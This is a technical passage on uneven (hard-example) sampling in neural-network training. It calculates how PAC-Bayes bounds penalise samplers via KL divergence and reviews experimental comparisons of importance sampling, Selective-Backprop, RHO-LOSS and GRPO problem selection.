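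London's method extends a result from uniform to adaptive sampling, but it needs a bound on the square or exponential of the gap, as in Theorems 1 and 2. A small expected gap under uniform sampling isn't enough, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average. A rare sequence with a large gap also barely affects the average, yet an adaptive sampler might draw it often. Xiong and colleagues bound only the expected gap, so their faster rate does not extend to adaptive samplers.

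## Calculating what the bound allows a given sampler to do

The guarantee that London's Theorem 2 gives for a sampler depends on the KL divergence of the whole run from uniform sampling. This divergence is easy to calculate, and it becomes very large when the sampler draws some examples much more often than others for most of the run.

### The divergence adds up over the draws

Under the uniform prior, every sequence of T indices has probability 1/n^T. Under the sampler, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities Q_t(i_t), where Q_t is the distribution at step t given the earlier draws. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum, and London uses this to write the divergence as

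KL(Q‖P) = Σ E_Q[ln(n Q_t(i_t))],

where the sum runs over the T steps. Each term is the average divergence of a single draw. The formula holds even if the sampler reacts to every earlier draw, so a constant preference produces a divergence proportional to T.

If the sampler treats all examples within a group alike, the calculation needs only two numbers: the group's share p of the data and its share q of the draws. The divergence per draw is then

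q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the divergence between two biased coins, as defined in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017). Any unevenness within a group adds to it.

With α = 0.2 and τ = 0.9, London's sampler eventually takes 28% of its draws from the 5% of examples that the model keeps misclassifying. For p = 0.05 and q = 0.28, the formula gives 0.482 − 0.200, or about 0.283 nats per draw.

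### One pass through 50,000 examples

London does not calculate a numerical value of his bound for any training run, so the figures that follow are a new calculation from his formula. Take n = T = 50,000, a loss between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. Setting both stability terms, β and κ, to zero makes the bound look better than it really is and leaves

Gap(S, Q) ≤ √(2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ))/n).

With uniform sampling, the bound is 0.012. A sampler that gives 28% of its draws to the 5% group throughout the run has a total divergence of about 14,100 nats, which raises the bound to 0.75. For a classifier with no training errors, this guarantees only that it gets at least a quarter of new examples right on average. After about 88,400 draws, or 1.8 passes through the data, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous, because no gap can be larger than 1.

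Solving the formula for the divergence shows that it can be at most ng²/2 − ln(2/δ) if the gap is to stay below g. For g = 0.1 that is 246 nats, enough for about 870 draws at the 28% share. Each draw in a batch counts separately, so this allows fewer than nine batches of 100.

More data does not help if training still makes a full pass. With a million examples, the budget grows to about 5,000 nats, but a pass also takes 20 times as many draws, so the sampler can still use the 28% share for only about 1.8% of one pass.

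The stability terms greatly reduce the divergence that the bound allows. London's Corollary 1 covers strongly convex objectives. If the gradient bound λ and the curvature μ are both 1, its bound for uniform sampling is 0.078 instead of 0.012, and a gap of 0.1 allows only 2.4 nats, or eight draws at the 28% share.

However, London's sampler needs several passes to get near 28%. If the same 5% of examples stay misclassified, the first pass produces only about 58 nats, and the bound without stability terms is 0.05. The total exceeds 246 nats after about 1.7 passes. The figure of 14,100 nats therefore applies to one pass after the weights have settled, or to a sampler that starts with a strong preference.

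### The bound that is linear in the divergence

Zhou, Lei and Kabán's 2023 bound is linear in the divergence and is useful only if the divergence stays well below √n, here 224 nats. At 14,100 nats, the bound is about 63, even if we omit the stability term and set the hidden constant to 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would leave 19 nats of divergence, or 68 draws at the 28% share.

The constant in the proof is larger than 1. Zhou and colleagues add 3 to the divergence and multiply the divergence term by at least 8, which gives at least 0.21 for uniform sampling. The stability term makes the bound much worse. For a smooth convex objective with λ = 1, T = n and step size 1/√T, their constants give more than 27,000 for uniform sampling, while London's Theorem 2 gives about 15, and both bounds are vacuous. Zhou and colleagues improve the rate as n grows, but 50,000 examples are far too few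 for that rate to matter with these constants.

Zhou and colleagues consider a divergence of order n unlikely because one can choose the posterior to keep it small. With London's sampler, the divergence is 58 nats in the first pass, well below √n, but the total exceeds √n in the second. Once the weights have settled, every further pass adds 0.283n nats, so long training with persistent errors normally produces a divergence of order n.

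The 2023 proof drops the term M√(χ²(Q‖P) + 1)/n² as negligible. For a sampler that gives 28% of its draws to the 5% group from the start, this term exceeds M, the largest possible gap, at the 58th draw. Keeping it below M for all 50,000 draws would require replacing n² with n raised to a power of about 1,700.

### The bound for non-convex training

In London's Theorem 1, which allows non-convex objectives, each independent draw multiplies χ² + 1 by a further factor. At the 28% share, this factor is

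0.28²/0.05 + 0.72²/0.95 = 2.11.

With the stability term set to zero and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.028 for uniform sampling. The bound exceeds 0.1 at the fourth uneven draw and 1 at the tenth. Over 50,000 draws, χ² + 1 grows to more than 16,000 digits.

Zhou and colleagues' version for the average over data sets avoids the division by δ, but it still allows only seven uneven draws before it passes 0.1. London's version stays below 0.1 for a whole pass only if the sampler gives the 5% group no more than about 5.2% of the draws. So although these theorems formally cover uneven sampling in neural networks, they give it almost no support.

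### How α, τ and the scores limit the divergence

So far the calculation has assumed a known share of draws. London's Theorems 4 and 5 instead limit the divergence of his algorithm using the two parameters and the scores f of the examples drawn. The log-weight of an example after k draws is

ln q_i = α(f_k + τf_{k−1} + τ²f_{k−2} + ...),

where f_k is its score at the kth draw. The divergence of one draw is the average log-weight of the example drawn, minus the logarithm of the mean weight over all examples.

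Theorem 4 replaces the logarithm of the mean weight with the mean of the log-weights, which is never larger. The total divergence is therefore at most

KL(Q‖P) ≤ Σ E_Q[ln q_{i_t} − (1/n) Σ ln q_i],

with all weights taken just before draw t. The bound is small if the drawn examples have about the same accumulated scores as the rest of the data. It overestimates the divergence of each draw by exactly KL(P_t‖Q_t), the divergence measured in the opposite direction, where P_t is uniform over the n examples. In the running example, the settled log-weight is 2 for misclassified examples and 0 for the others, so Theorem 4 gives 2(0.28 − 0.05), or 0.46 nats per draw instead of 0.283.

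If scores are never negative, the second term in Theorem 4 only helps, and Theorem 5 drops it. What remains is how much each score contributes to later draws. A score counts fully the next time the sampler draws the same example, then τ times as much, then τ² times, and so on. These factors add up to at most 1/(1 − τ), which gives

KL(Q‖P) ≤ (α/(1 − τ)) Σ E_Q[f(z_{i_t}, h_t)],

where the sum runs over the first T − 1 draws.

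With the zero-one error as the score, the sum is the expected number of draws on which the updated model is wrong. For α = 0.2 and τ = 0.9, each such draw adds at most 2 nats, so the budget of 246 nats allows 123 of them in the whole run. Once the share of such draws settles at 28%, Theorem 5 gives 0.56 nats per draw, about twice the true value.

Theorem 5 is much looser for mild samplers. If α is about 0.009 and τ is still 0.9, the 5% group settles at 5.4% of the draws. For 50,000 draws at that share, Theorem 5 gives 246 nats and Theorem 4 gives 20, while the true divergence is about 10. When α/(1 − τ) is small, the true divergence falls roughly with the square of this ratio, while Theorem 5's bound falls only in proportion to it. Tuning α to satisfy Theorem 5 would therefore give a sampler that barely differs from uniform sampling, even though the budget allows a much stronger preference.

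Theorem 5 better shows what happens as errors disappear. Suppose the model is wrong on half the drawn examples at first, and this error rate halves every 1,000 draws. The expected number of errors is about 720, however long training lasts. With α/(1 − τ) = 2, the divergence is at most 1,440 nats, and the bound without stability terms is 0.24 for 50,000 examples.

London concludes that fast convergence to a low maximal loss can improve generalisation, but warns that raising α or τ to speed up convergence may cancel the benefit. In his CIFAR-10 tests, a higher α reduced the training loss faster but lowered test accuracy.

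The argument also fails if some errors never disappear. A reviewer of London's paper warned that the sampler could keep choosing examples that no model can solve because their outcomes are inherently uncertain. The sum of scores then grows with T. The reviewer suggested scoring examples by only the uncertainty that more training can remove. Wrong labels cause the same problem unless the network memorises them.

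### Staying within the budget

One way to reduce the divergence is to mix the sampler with uniform sampling. If a share ρ of the draws comes from the uneven distribution Q_t and the rest are uniform, the convexity of the KL divergence gives

KL(ρQ_t + (1 − ρ)P_t‖P_t) ≤ ρ KL(Q_t‖P_t).

For a budget of 246 nats over 50,000 draws, this inequality guarantees that ρ = 1.7% stays within the budget. The exact calculation allows ρ = 10%, because the divergence of a mixture is roughly proportional to ρ² when ρ is small. With ρ = 10%, the 5% group gets 7.3% of the draws.

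Another way is to keep the full preference but use it only briefly. The table compares these options for 50,000 examples and 50,000 draws, again without the stability terms. The third column is the number of extra draws the 5% group gets compared with uniform sampling.

| Sampler | Share of draws for the 5% group | Additional draws | Divergence (nats) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven throughout | 28% | 11,500 | 14,100 | 0.75 |
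| Half uneven, half uniform | 16.5% | 5,750 | 4,460 | 0.42 |
| Uneven for 5,000 draws, then uniform | 28%, then 5% | 1,150 | 1,410 | 0.24 |
| Uneven for 870 draws, then uniform | 28%, then 5% | 200 | 246 | 0.10 |
| One tenth uneven, nine tenths uniform | 7.3% | 1,150 | 245 | 0.10 |

For the same divergence, a mild preference throughout the run gives the group almost six times as many extra draws as a short period at full strength. The half-and-half mixture works well for convergence but is still far too uneven for this bound.

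A short period of uneven sampling can still be the better choice if the timing matters. The KL term in Theorem 2 does not depend on when the uneven draws happen, so the sampler can make them when they save the most steps. A sampler that uses importance weights would often save the most steps late in training, when only a few examples still have large gradients, but London's results do not cover such samplers.

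The third option is to let the sampler return to uniform by itself as the errors disappear. In London's CIFAR-10 experiments, the sampler moved away from uniform quickly in the early iterations, then gradually returned as the training loss levelled off. However, this does not guarantee any particular total.

A program can enforce a divergence budget by keeping two running sums, W = Σ q_i and V = Σ q_i ln q_i. The divergence of the next draw is V/W − ln(W/n). Changing one weight changes only one term in each sum, so the update takes constant time. The program adds up these divergences, counting each one b times for a batch of b independent draws, and switches to uniform sampling before the total exceeds the budget. The divergence of the whole run then stays within the budget for every data set, even if some examples remain misclassified.

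Extending Theorem 4 to non-uniform priors, which another reviewer asked about, is less promising. When examples are drawn independently from the same source, an example's index in the training set gives no information about its difficulty, so a prior that favoured certain indices would favour the hard examples only by chance.

### A vacuous bound does not mean poor generalisation

A large divergence shows that the sampler differs from the prior, but not that the difference is harmful. Suppose we pick 2,500 of the 50,000 examples at random before seeing the data, and the sampler gives them 28% of the draws. Its divergence from uniform sampling is the same 14,100 nats. Because these probabilities do not depend on the data, we could use them as the prior instead, which would reduce the divergence to zero without changing the trained model.

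The bound is so conservative because it must also hold for samplers that search for index sequences with low training error. A sampler that favours misclassified examples depends on the data in a much more limited way, but the KL divergence does not measure this difference.

Ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds, which place the prior on the model's parameters, can be vacuous even when a model generalises well. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) compares bounds for six models trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. The ordinary bounds exceed 100% for models with about 100,000 parameters or more, yet the deep convolutional networks misclassify only 0.8–1.0% of 10,000 test images. The paper's own bound for these networks is 8.8–9.4%.

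Even the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks remain much weaker than estimates from held-out data, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). With 10,000 held-out examples not used to train or choose the model, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, regardless of the sampler or its divergence.

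## Testing whether uneven sampling helped

The bounds in the last section are too loose to show whether a strongly uneven sampler improved a model, so an experiment is needed. The basic design is to train one model with the uneven sampler and another with uniform sampling, then compare them on data neither has seen. Careless choices in this comparison can produce a false gain or hide a real one, and most of the experiments described below have at least one such weakness.

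### Setting up a fair comparison

Two samplers can be compared by measuring the loss of the models they produce on the same few thousand training examples, picked uniformly before training starts. With 5,000 examples, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Losses on the training batches are no use for this comparison, because an uneven sampler fills its batches with high-loss examples. These losses can also fall when the sampler returns to uniform, even if the model hasn't changed.

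Comparing models after the same number of steps ignores the time spent scoring examples. A RHO-LOSS step should take about 4.3 times as long as an ordinary one because of its extra forward passes, and *No Train No Gain* measured about 5.3 times. A method like this could need only a quarter as many steps and still finish later than ordinary training. Running times also vary between machines, so *No Train No Gain* multiplies the number of steps in a run by the average time per step on one reference machine.

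The two samplers may also need different learning rates. Importance weights can reduce the noise and so allow larger steps. Leaving them out usually makes the average gradient longer, which acts like a higher learning rate. In Kawaguchi and Lu's tests on CIFAR-10, tuning the learning rate improved ordinary SGD by 1.14 percentage points, more than switching to ordered SGD did at either rate. A fair test uses the same search over learning rates for both samplers, with validation data separate from the test set.

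The learning-rate schedule can make a comparison unfair even when both runs start at the same rate. Networks usually reach their best accuracy only when the learning rate is close to zero. Suppose both methods run for the same number of steps, with a rate that falls steadily to zero, and the new method takes 8 hours while the baseline takes 12. After 8 hours the new method has finished, but the baseline's learning rate is still a third of its initial value, so the baseline looks worse than it would if its schedule had also ended at 8 hours. *No Train No Gain* avoids this by fixing a time budget, making every schedule end with it, and comparing only the final models.

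Differences between samplers are often below one percentage point, so they could be due to chance. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test images, there are 300 that only the new model classifies correctly and 260 that only the baseline does. The new model's accuracy is then 0.4 points higher, with a standard error of about 0.24 points, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The comparison also needs several runs with different random seeds, because two runs of the same method can differ by this much.

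The main weakness of hard-example sampling doesn't show up on clean benchmark data, so the comparison also needs runs with deliberately wrong training labels and a correctly labelled test set. Some of the wrong labels should name a similar class, as human mistakes often do. Average accuracy can also hide differences in accuracy on rare classes. Mindermann and colleagues kept all the images from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 but only 6% of those from the other 80. Selection by loss or gradient norm picked the rare classes more often than uniform sampling did, while RHO-LOSS picked them somewhat less often. Anyone who samples unevenly to learn rare cases should report accuracy on those cases separately.

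### Early gains on small images

London tested his sampler on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network and batches of 100. He paired each of two scores (the zero-one error and 1 − p) with each of two update rules (SGD with falling step sizes, and AdaGrad, which sets a separate step size for each parameter). He tuned the settings by cross-validation and ran each method ten times. All four combinations reduced the training loss faster than uniform sampling with the same update rule.

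The effect on new data was smaller. With AdaGrad, uneven sampling modestly but consistently improved test accuracy early in training, though a high α reduced it. The sampler gradually returned to uniform, so most of the uneven draws came early in training. London compared progress by training iteration and did not add wrong labels, so the results don't show how much time the sampler saves or how well it works on noisy data.

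Katharopoulos and Fleuret made a stricter comparison in 2018. They gave every method the same amount of time, including the time spent scoring examples, and tied the learning-rate schedule to elapsed time. Averaged over three runs, their sampler lowered test error from 8.7% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 34% to 32% on CIFAR-100. Training loss fell by a much larger proportion than test error, to less than a tenth of its value under uniform sampling on CIFAR-10 and about a third on CIFAR-100.

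They also took a network trained on a large image collection and fine-tuned it to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. After half an hour, test error was 28.1% with their sampler and 33.7% with uniform sampling. Many examples become easy soon after fine-tuning starts, which favours uneven sampling. But both methods used a learning rate of 0.001, and a higher rate might have helped the uniform run catch up. In a third test, a recurrent network read handwritten digits one pixel at a time. After an hour, the error was 10.6% with their sampler and 11.4% with uniform sampling, while sampling in proportion to the loss slowed training.

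### Later tests of importance sampling

Later tests of the same method gave very different results. Salaün and colleagues compared several samplers after equal numbers of steps and after equal time. The table shows test accuracy at equal time for recognising objects from sets of 3D points and for classifying small photographs from CIFAR-100 and the larger Tiny-ImageNet.

| Method | 3D points | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
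|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 82.2% | 73.8% | 47.4% |
| Sampling by loss, with weights | 82.5% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| Katharopoulos and Fleuret's method | 81.8% | 60.8% | 26.3% |
| Salaün and colleagues' method | 82.9% | 74.3% | 48.5% |

Katharopoulos and Fleuret's method did worse than uniform sampling on all three tasks, including the one where they had reported a gain. Salaün and colleagues describe that method's scores as highly correlated with their own, yet when they put those scores into their own algorithm, accuracy on CIFAR-100 after equal steps was 43.6%, compared with 74.3% for their own scores. Such a large gap between similar scores suggests a problem with tuning or implementation rather than with the scores themselves. The comparison between Salaün and colleagues' method and uniform sampling is more reliable, and it showed a gain of 0.5 to 1.1 points.

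Kutsuna also tested Katharopoulos and Fleuret's method, drawing each batch of 128 from 1,024 scored candidates. On chest X-rays, it raised mean average precision (how well the model ranks images with each disease above those without it) from 24.7% to 25.4% after 70,000 steps. But each step took 1.36 seconds instead of 0.445, so uniform sampling could have run about three times as many steps in the same time. On CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method was unstable. In one setting, its average error after 140,000 steps was 16.8%, compared with 12.7% for ordinary training.

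Kutsuna's own sampler uses importance weights and avoids the extra forward passes. It stores a moving average of ‖s − y‖ for each example and adds the standard deviation of the recent values, so it picks examples with unstable scores more often. On the chest X-rays, each step took 0.446 seconds, almost the same as an ordinary step, and mean average precision after 70,000 steps rose to 25.7%.

Kutsuna repeated the comparison over five seeds and several run lengths, with a learning rate that reached zero at the end of each run. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the sampler reduced the error from 12.0% to 10.5% after 6,250 steps, but only from 9.2% to 8.8% after 25,000. On CINIC-10, the result depended on the weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the parameters. After 140,000 steps, the sampler reduced the error from 13.5% to 13.1% with one weight decay setting,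 but both methods had an error of 12.7% with the other.

Some of these gains could come from the learning rate rather than the sampling. All methods started from the same rate, but Kutsuna's algorithm raised its own as the variance fell, which could have helped by itself if the original rate was too low for short runs. A run with uniform sampling and a tuned rate would have tested this. With Adam, which scales the steps automatically, the gains were mostly smaller. On Fashion-MNIST after 25,000 steps, for instance, the error fell from 9.1% to 8.8%.

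### Selective-Backprop and the cost of a pass

A sampler can also save time by making each pass through the data faster. *Accelerating Deep Learning by Focusing on the Biggest Losers* (Jiang, Wong and colleagues, 2019) introduced Selective-Backprop, which runs a forward pass on every example but a backward pass only on some, and uses no importance weights. It selects an example with probability u^b, where u is the percentile of the example's loss among recent losses, from 0 to 1, and b sets how strongly the method favours high losses. Since percentiles are spread evenly, the average probability is 1/(b + 1). With b = 2, the method selects a third of the examples, including 81% of those at the 90th percentile and 1% of those at the 10th.

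If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, ordinary training takes 3 units of time per example. Jiang and colleagues' implementation takes 1 unit to score each example and another 3 to train on each selected one. Selecting a third of the examples reduces the average to 2 units per example, which makes a pass over the data 1.5 times faster. Selecting half makes it 1.2 times faster, and selecting a quarter 1.7 times.

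These ratios explain most of the measured speed-ups. Jiang and colleagues measured how long training took to come within 10%, 20% and 40% of the final error of ordinary training. The method was 1.2 to 1.5 times faster on CIFAR-10, where it selected a third of the examples, and 1.2 times faster on CIFAR-100, where it selected half. Each pass thus made about as much progress as an ordinary one in less time. The exception was SVHN, a set of about 600,000 house-number images, where the method was 3.4 to 3.5 times faster, much more than the shorter passes can explain. Reusing the losses for three passes at a time saved another 26% on average.

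The learning-rate schedule makes these speed-ups hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues lowered the rate after fixed numbers of passes, so Selective-Backprop reached each reduction earlier in time. *No Train No Gain* lists the study among those with this problem. Jiang and colleagues did not compare Selective-Backprop with uniform training on a schedule compressed to the same running time, though they also tried a schedule with reductions 20% earlier for all methods. Across both schedules, versions of Selective-Backprop produced 72% of the best combinations of time and error on CIFAR-10, and uniform training produced 10%. On CIFAR-100, the shares were 47% and 43%. But they tried Selective-Backprop at several selection rates, which gave it more chances to produce a best result.

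Ordinary training reached the lowest final error when training ran for a very long time. Selecting fewer examples sped up early training but could raise the final error. The method is therefore most useful when there isn't enough time for ordinary training to converge.

### How wrong labels change the result

The selection rule gives a simple estimate of how many updates go to wrong labels. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong and those examples have the highest losses. Their share of the selected examples is then

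1 − (1 − ε)^(b + 1).

For b = 2, this is 3% when 1% of the labels are wrong, 27% when 10% are wrong and 49% when 20% are wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested these three noise levels on CIFAR-10. Selective-Backprop sped up training at all three. At 1% and 10%, its final error was comparable to that of ordinary training. At 20%, the network fitted the wrong labels and the final error rose.

Always picking the examples with the highest losses is much riskier. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a method that trains only on the tenth of the examples with the highest losses may train almost entirely on mislabelled ones. Mindermann and colleagues tested this kind of selection with 10% of the labels changed at random. The table gives final test accuracy, averaged over two to four runs.

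| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 10% noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 87% | 85% | 54% | 50% |
| Highest loss | 90% | 28% | 42% | 4% |
| Largest gradient norm | 61% | 23% | 42% | 4% |
| Gradient-norm sampling with weights | 89% | 84% | 55% | 48% |
| RHO-LOSS | 91% | 91% | 61% | 60% |

On clean CIFAR-10, selecting the examples with the highest losses appears to improve on uniform sampling. With noisy labels, the same method loses 62 percentage points, so anyone who tested only on clean data would choose a sampler that fails badly in practice. Gradient-norm sampling with importance weights stays close to uniform sampling, as expected from the argument for correction. The weights may not be the only reason, because this version also draws examples at random in proportion to their scores instead of always taking the top tenth.

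RHO-LOSS performs best in all four columns, but the comparison on CIFAR gives it an advantage. All methods trained on half of the images, but RHO-LOSS also needs a second model, which learned from the other half. The uniform run never used those images, though a practitioner could have added them to its training set. Mindermann and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they found similar speed-ups on clean data without held-out images.

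The test of RHO-LOSS on Clothing-1M, more than a million clothing photographs with noisy labels from the web, is fairer on this point because the baselines could use all the training data. RHO-LOSS reached 69% accuracy in 2 epochs, while uniform sampling took 30, and its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for uniform sampling. Across several network types, it needed 18 times fewer steps on average to match uniform sampling. It used only 2.7 times fewer arithmetic operations, because it also had to score examples and train a second model. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that choosing examples can save computation on noisy data with many near-duplicates.

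### Language-model pretraining at equal compute

Mindermann and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on two classification tasks. In the first, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the model reached 75% accuracy in 3 epochs with RHO-LOSS and 34 with uniform sampling, and its final accuracy was 80% and 76% respectively. In the second, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, it reached 90% accuracy in 3 epochs with RHO-LOSS and 6 with uniform sampling. These figures again exclude scoring time, and both methods trained on half the data.

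*No Train No Gain* tested whether RHO-LOSS and Selective-Backprop also help when a model learns language from scratch. It trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT to fill in missing words, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on one graphics card. In each run, the learning rate fell to its final value within the budget. The budget included the time spent choosing examples, but not the six hours spent training RHO-LOSS's second model, because several runs could share that model.

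Neither Selective-Backprop nor RHO-LOSS beat uniform sampling. After 24 hours, the loss on new web text was 2.10 for uniform sampling, 2.18 for Selective-Backprop and 2.16 for RHO-LOSS. The models then learned the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Their average scores over three seeds were as follows.

| Training budget | Uniform sampling | Selective-Backprop | RHO-LOSS |
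|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.3 | 75.7 |
| 12 hours | 77.8 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.9 | 77.8 |

On SuperGLUE, a harder collection, the differences were small and inconsistent. With a 12-hour budget, neither method improved the validation loss, whether the training text was web pages, books and Wikipedia, or a mixture that included code and scientific articles.

Scoring time does not fully explain the result. In a further 12-hour test that excluded this time and gave every method the same number of updates, the chosen examples were still hardly more useful than random ones. RHO-LOSS had a slightly lower validation loss than uniform sampling (2.19 compared with 2.21) but a lower GLUE score (77.2 compared with 77.8). Selective-Backprop had a validation loss of 2.23 and a GLUE score of 77.9.

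One possible reason is that the main runs used less than one pass through the data, so the model never spent time repeating examples it had already learned. Each example was also a passage of 128 word pieces, and averaging the loss over the missing words probably makes scores vary less between passages than between single images. Uneven sampling can help little if examples have similar scores. The results cover small models trained for at most a day, so they do not rule out gains in larger runs, but a speed-up on images is poor evidence for one in language modelling.

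### Choosing problems for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives language models a different reason to avoid easy examples. In GRPO, the model makes G attempts at each problem, and each attempt j gets a reward r_j, here 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each attempt,

A_j = (r_j − m)/(s + c),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from limits on the size of the update, the model's parameters move in the direction

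(1/G) Σ A_j ∇ ln π(o_j),

where π(o_j) is the probability that the model produces attempt o_j.

A successful attempt gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets 0. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The rewards then provide no gradient, although a separate penalty for moving away from the starting model may still provide one. If one of four attempts succeeds, the mean is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while the other three become less likely.

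A problem that the model solves with probability p gives a mixture of successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For G = 8, the chance that a group is useful is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Getting one useful group at p = 0.01 or 0.99 therefore takes about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, so a problem that the model almost never solves wastes as much computation as one it almost always solves.

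Useful groups also carry more information when p is near one half. Without the division by s + c, the expected update is (1 − 1/G)∇p, which points towards a higher chance of success. Writing p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) gives ∇p = p(1 − p)∇v, which for the same ∇v is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this ratio to about 5 in large groups, but it also changes the objective from p to 2 arcsin √p. Problems of intermediate difficulty for the current model are therefore usually the best for learning.

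Pikus and colleagues' results only partly fit this argument, because training on the problems that the starting model failed most often worked better than training on random ones. Such problems can become useful as the model improves, while easy ones soon give no gradient. The gains were largest on the object-tracking puzzle, but with so few test problems and accuracies near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of up to about 6 points. The smallest gain there, 4 points, could easily be chance. The mathematics and puzzle tests also used the same kinds of problem as the training, so testing for broader improvement would require other kinds.

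The compute budget should also include the attempts used to measure difficulty. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems take 80,000 generations. Random selection doesn't need these generations, so their compute could go to training instead. The difficulty estimates are also rough. A problem with success probability p = 0.1 fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, so a filter that drops apparently unsolvable problems would often drop useful ones.

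A wrong answer key has the same role as a wrong label. If the model never produces the key's incorrect answer, all its attempts fail and the problem gives no gradient. If it sometimes does, GRPO rewards the mistake. Choosing the hardest problems makes this happen more often, so a sample of their answer keys is worth checking by hand before training.

### Recognising a sampler that is failing

One can test whether mislabelled examples dominate the draws by changing the labels of a random 1% of the training examples and recording how often the sampler picks them. Under uniform sampling they make up about 1% of the draws. If they make up 10%, and 5% of the original data have wrong labels of a similar kind, those original errors may account for about half of all draws. Human labelling mistakes can score differently from random ones, so it also helps to check the 100 most frequently drawn examples.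 If many have wrong labels, the sampler needs a bounded or noise-resistant score, importance weights, or more uniform draws.

Easy examples can become hard again if the model stops training on them. Jiang and colleagues followed five CIFAR-10 images and found that the images' chances of selection fluctuated more under Selective-Backprop than in ordinary training. With b = 2, an example at the 5th percentile of loss has a 0.25% chance of selection in each pass. Selective-Backprop can select the example more often if its loss rises, because it still runs a forward pass on every example. A sampler that relies on stored scores may keep using an outdated score for many passes.

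A simple check is to pick 1,000 examples that both models classify correctly early in training, then measure each model's error on them after every pass. If the error rises in the uneven run but not in the uniform one, the sampler is drawing these examples too rarely. The average training loss may not show this, because a large improvement on difficult examples can offset slightly worse results on many easy ones. Drawing a larger share of the examples uniformly, or updating the scores more often, should reduce the problem.

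A lower training loss with no improvement on new data, as in London's runs with high α, can have two causes. A plot of test error against training loss for the uneven and uniform runs can distinguish them, provided both training losses are measured on the same uniformly drawn examples. If the curves coincide, the uneven sampler reaches the same models sooner, and stopping earlier would keep the speed-up. If the uneven run has a higher test error at the same training loss, the sampler has changed what the model learns. Stopping earlier won't fix that, and the next things to try are a lower α, importance weights and cleaner labels.
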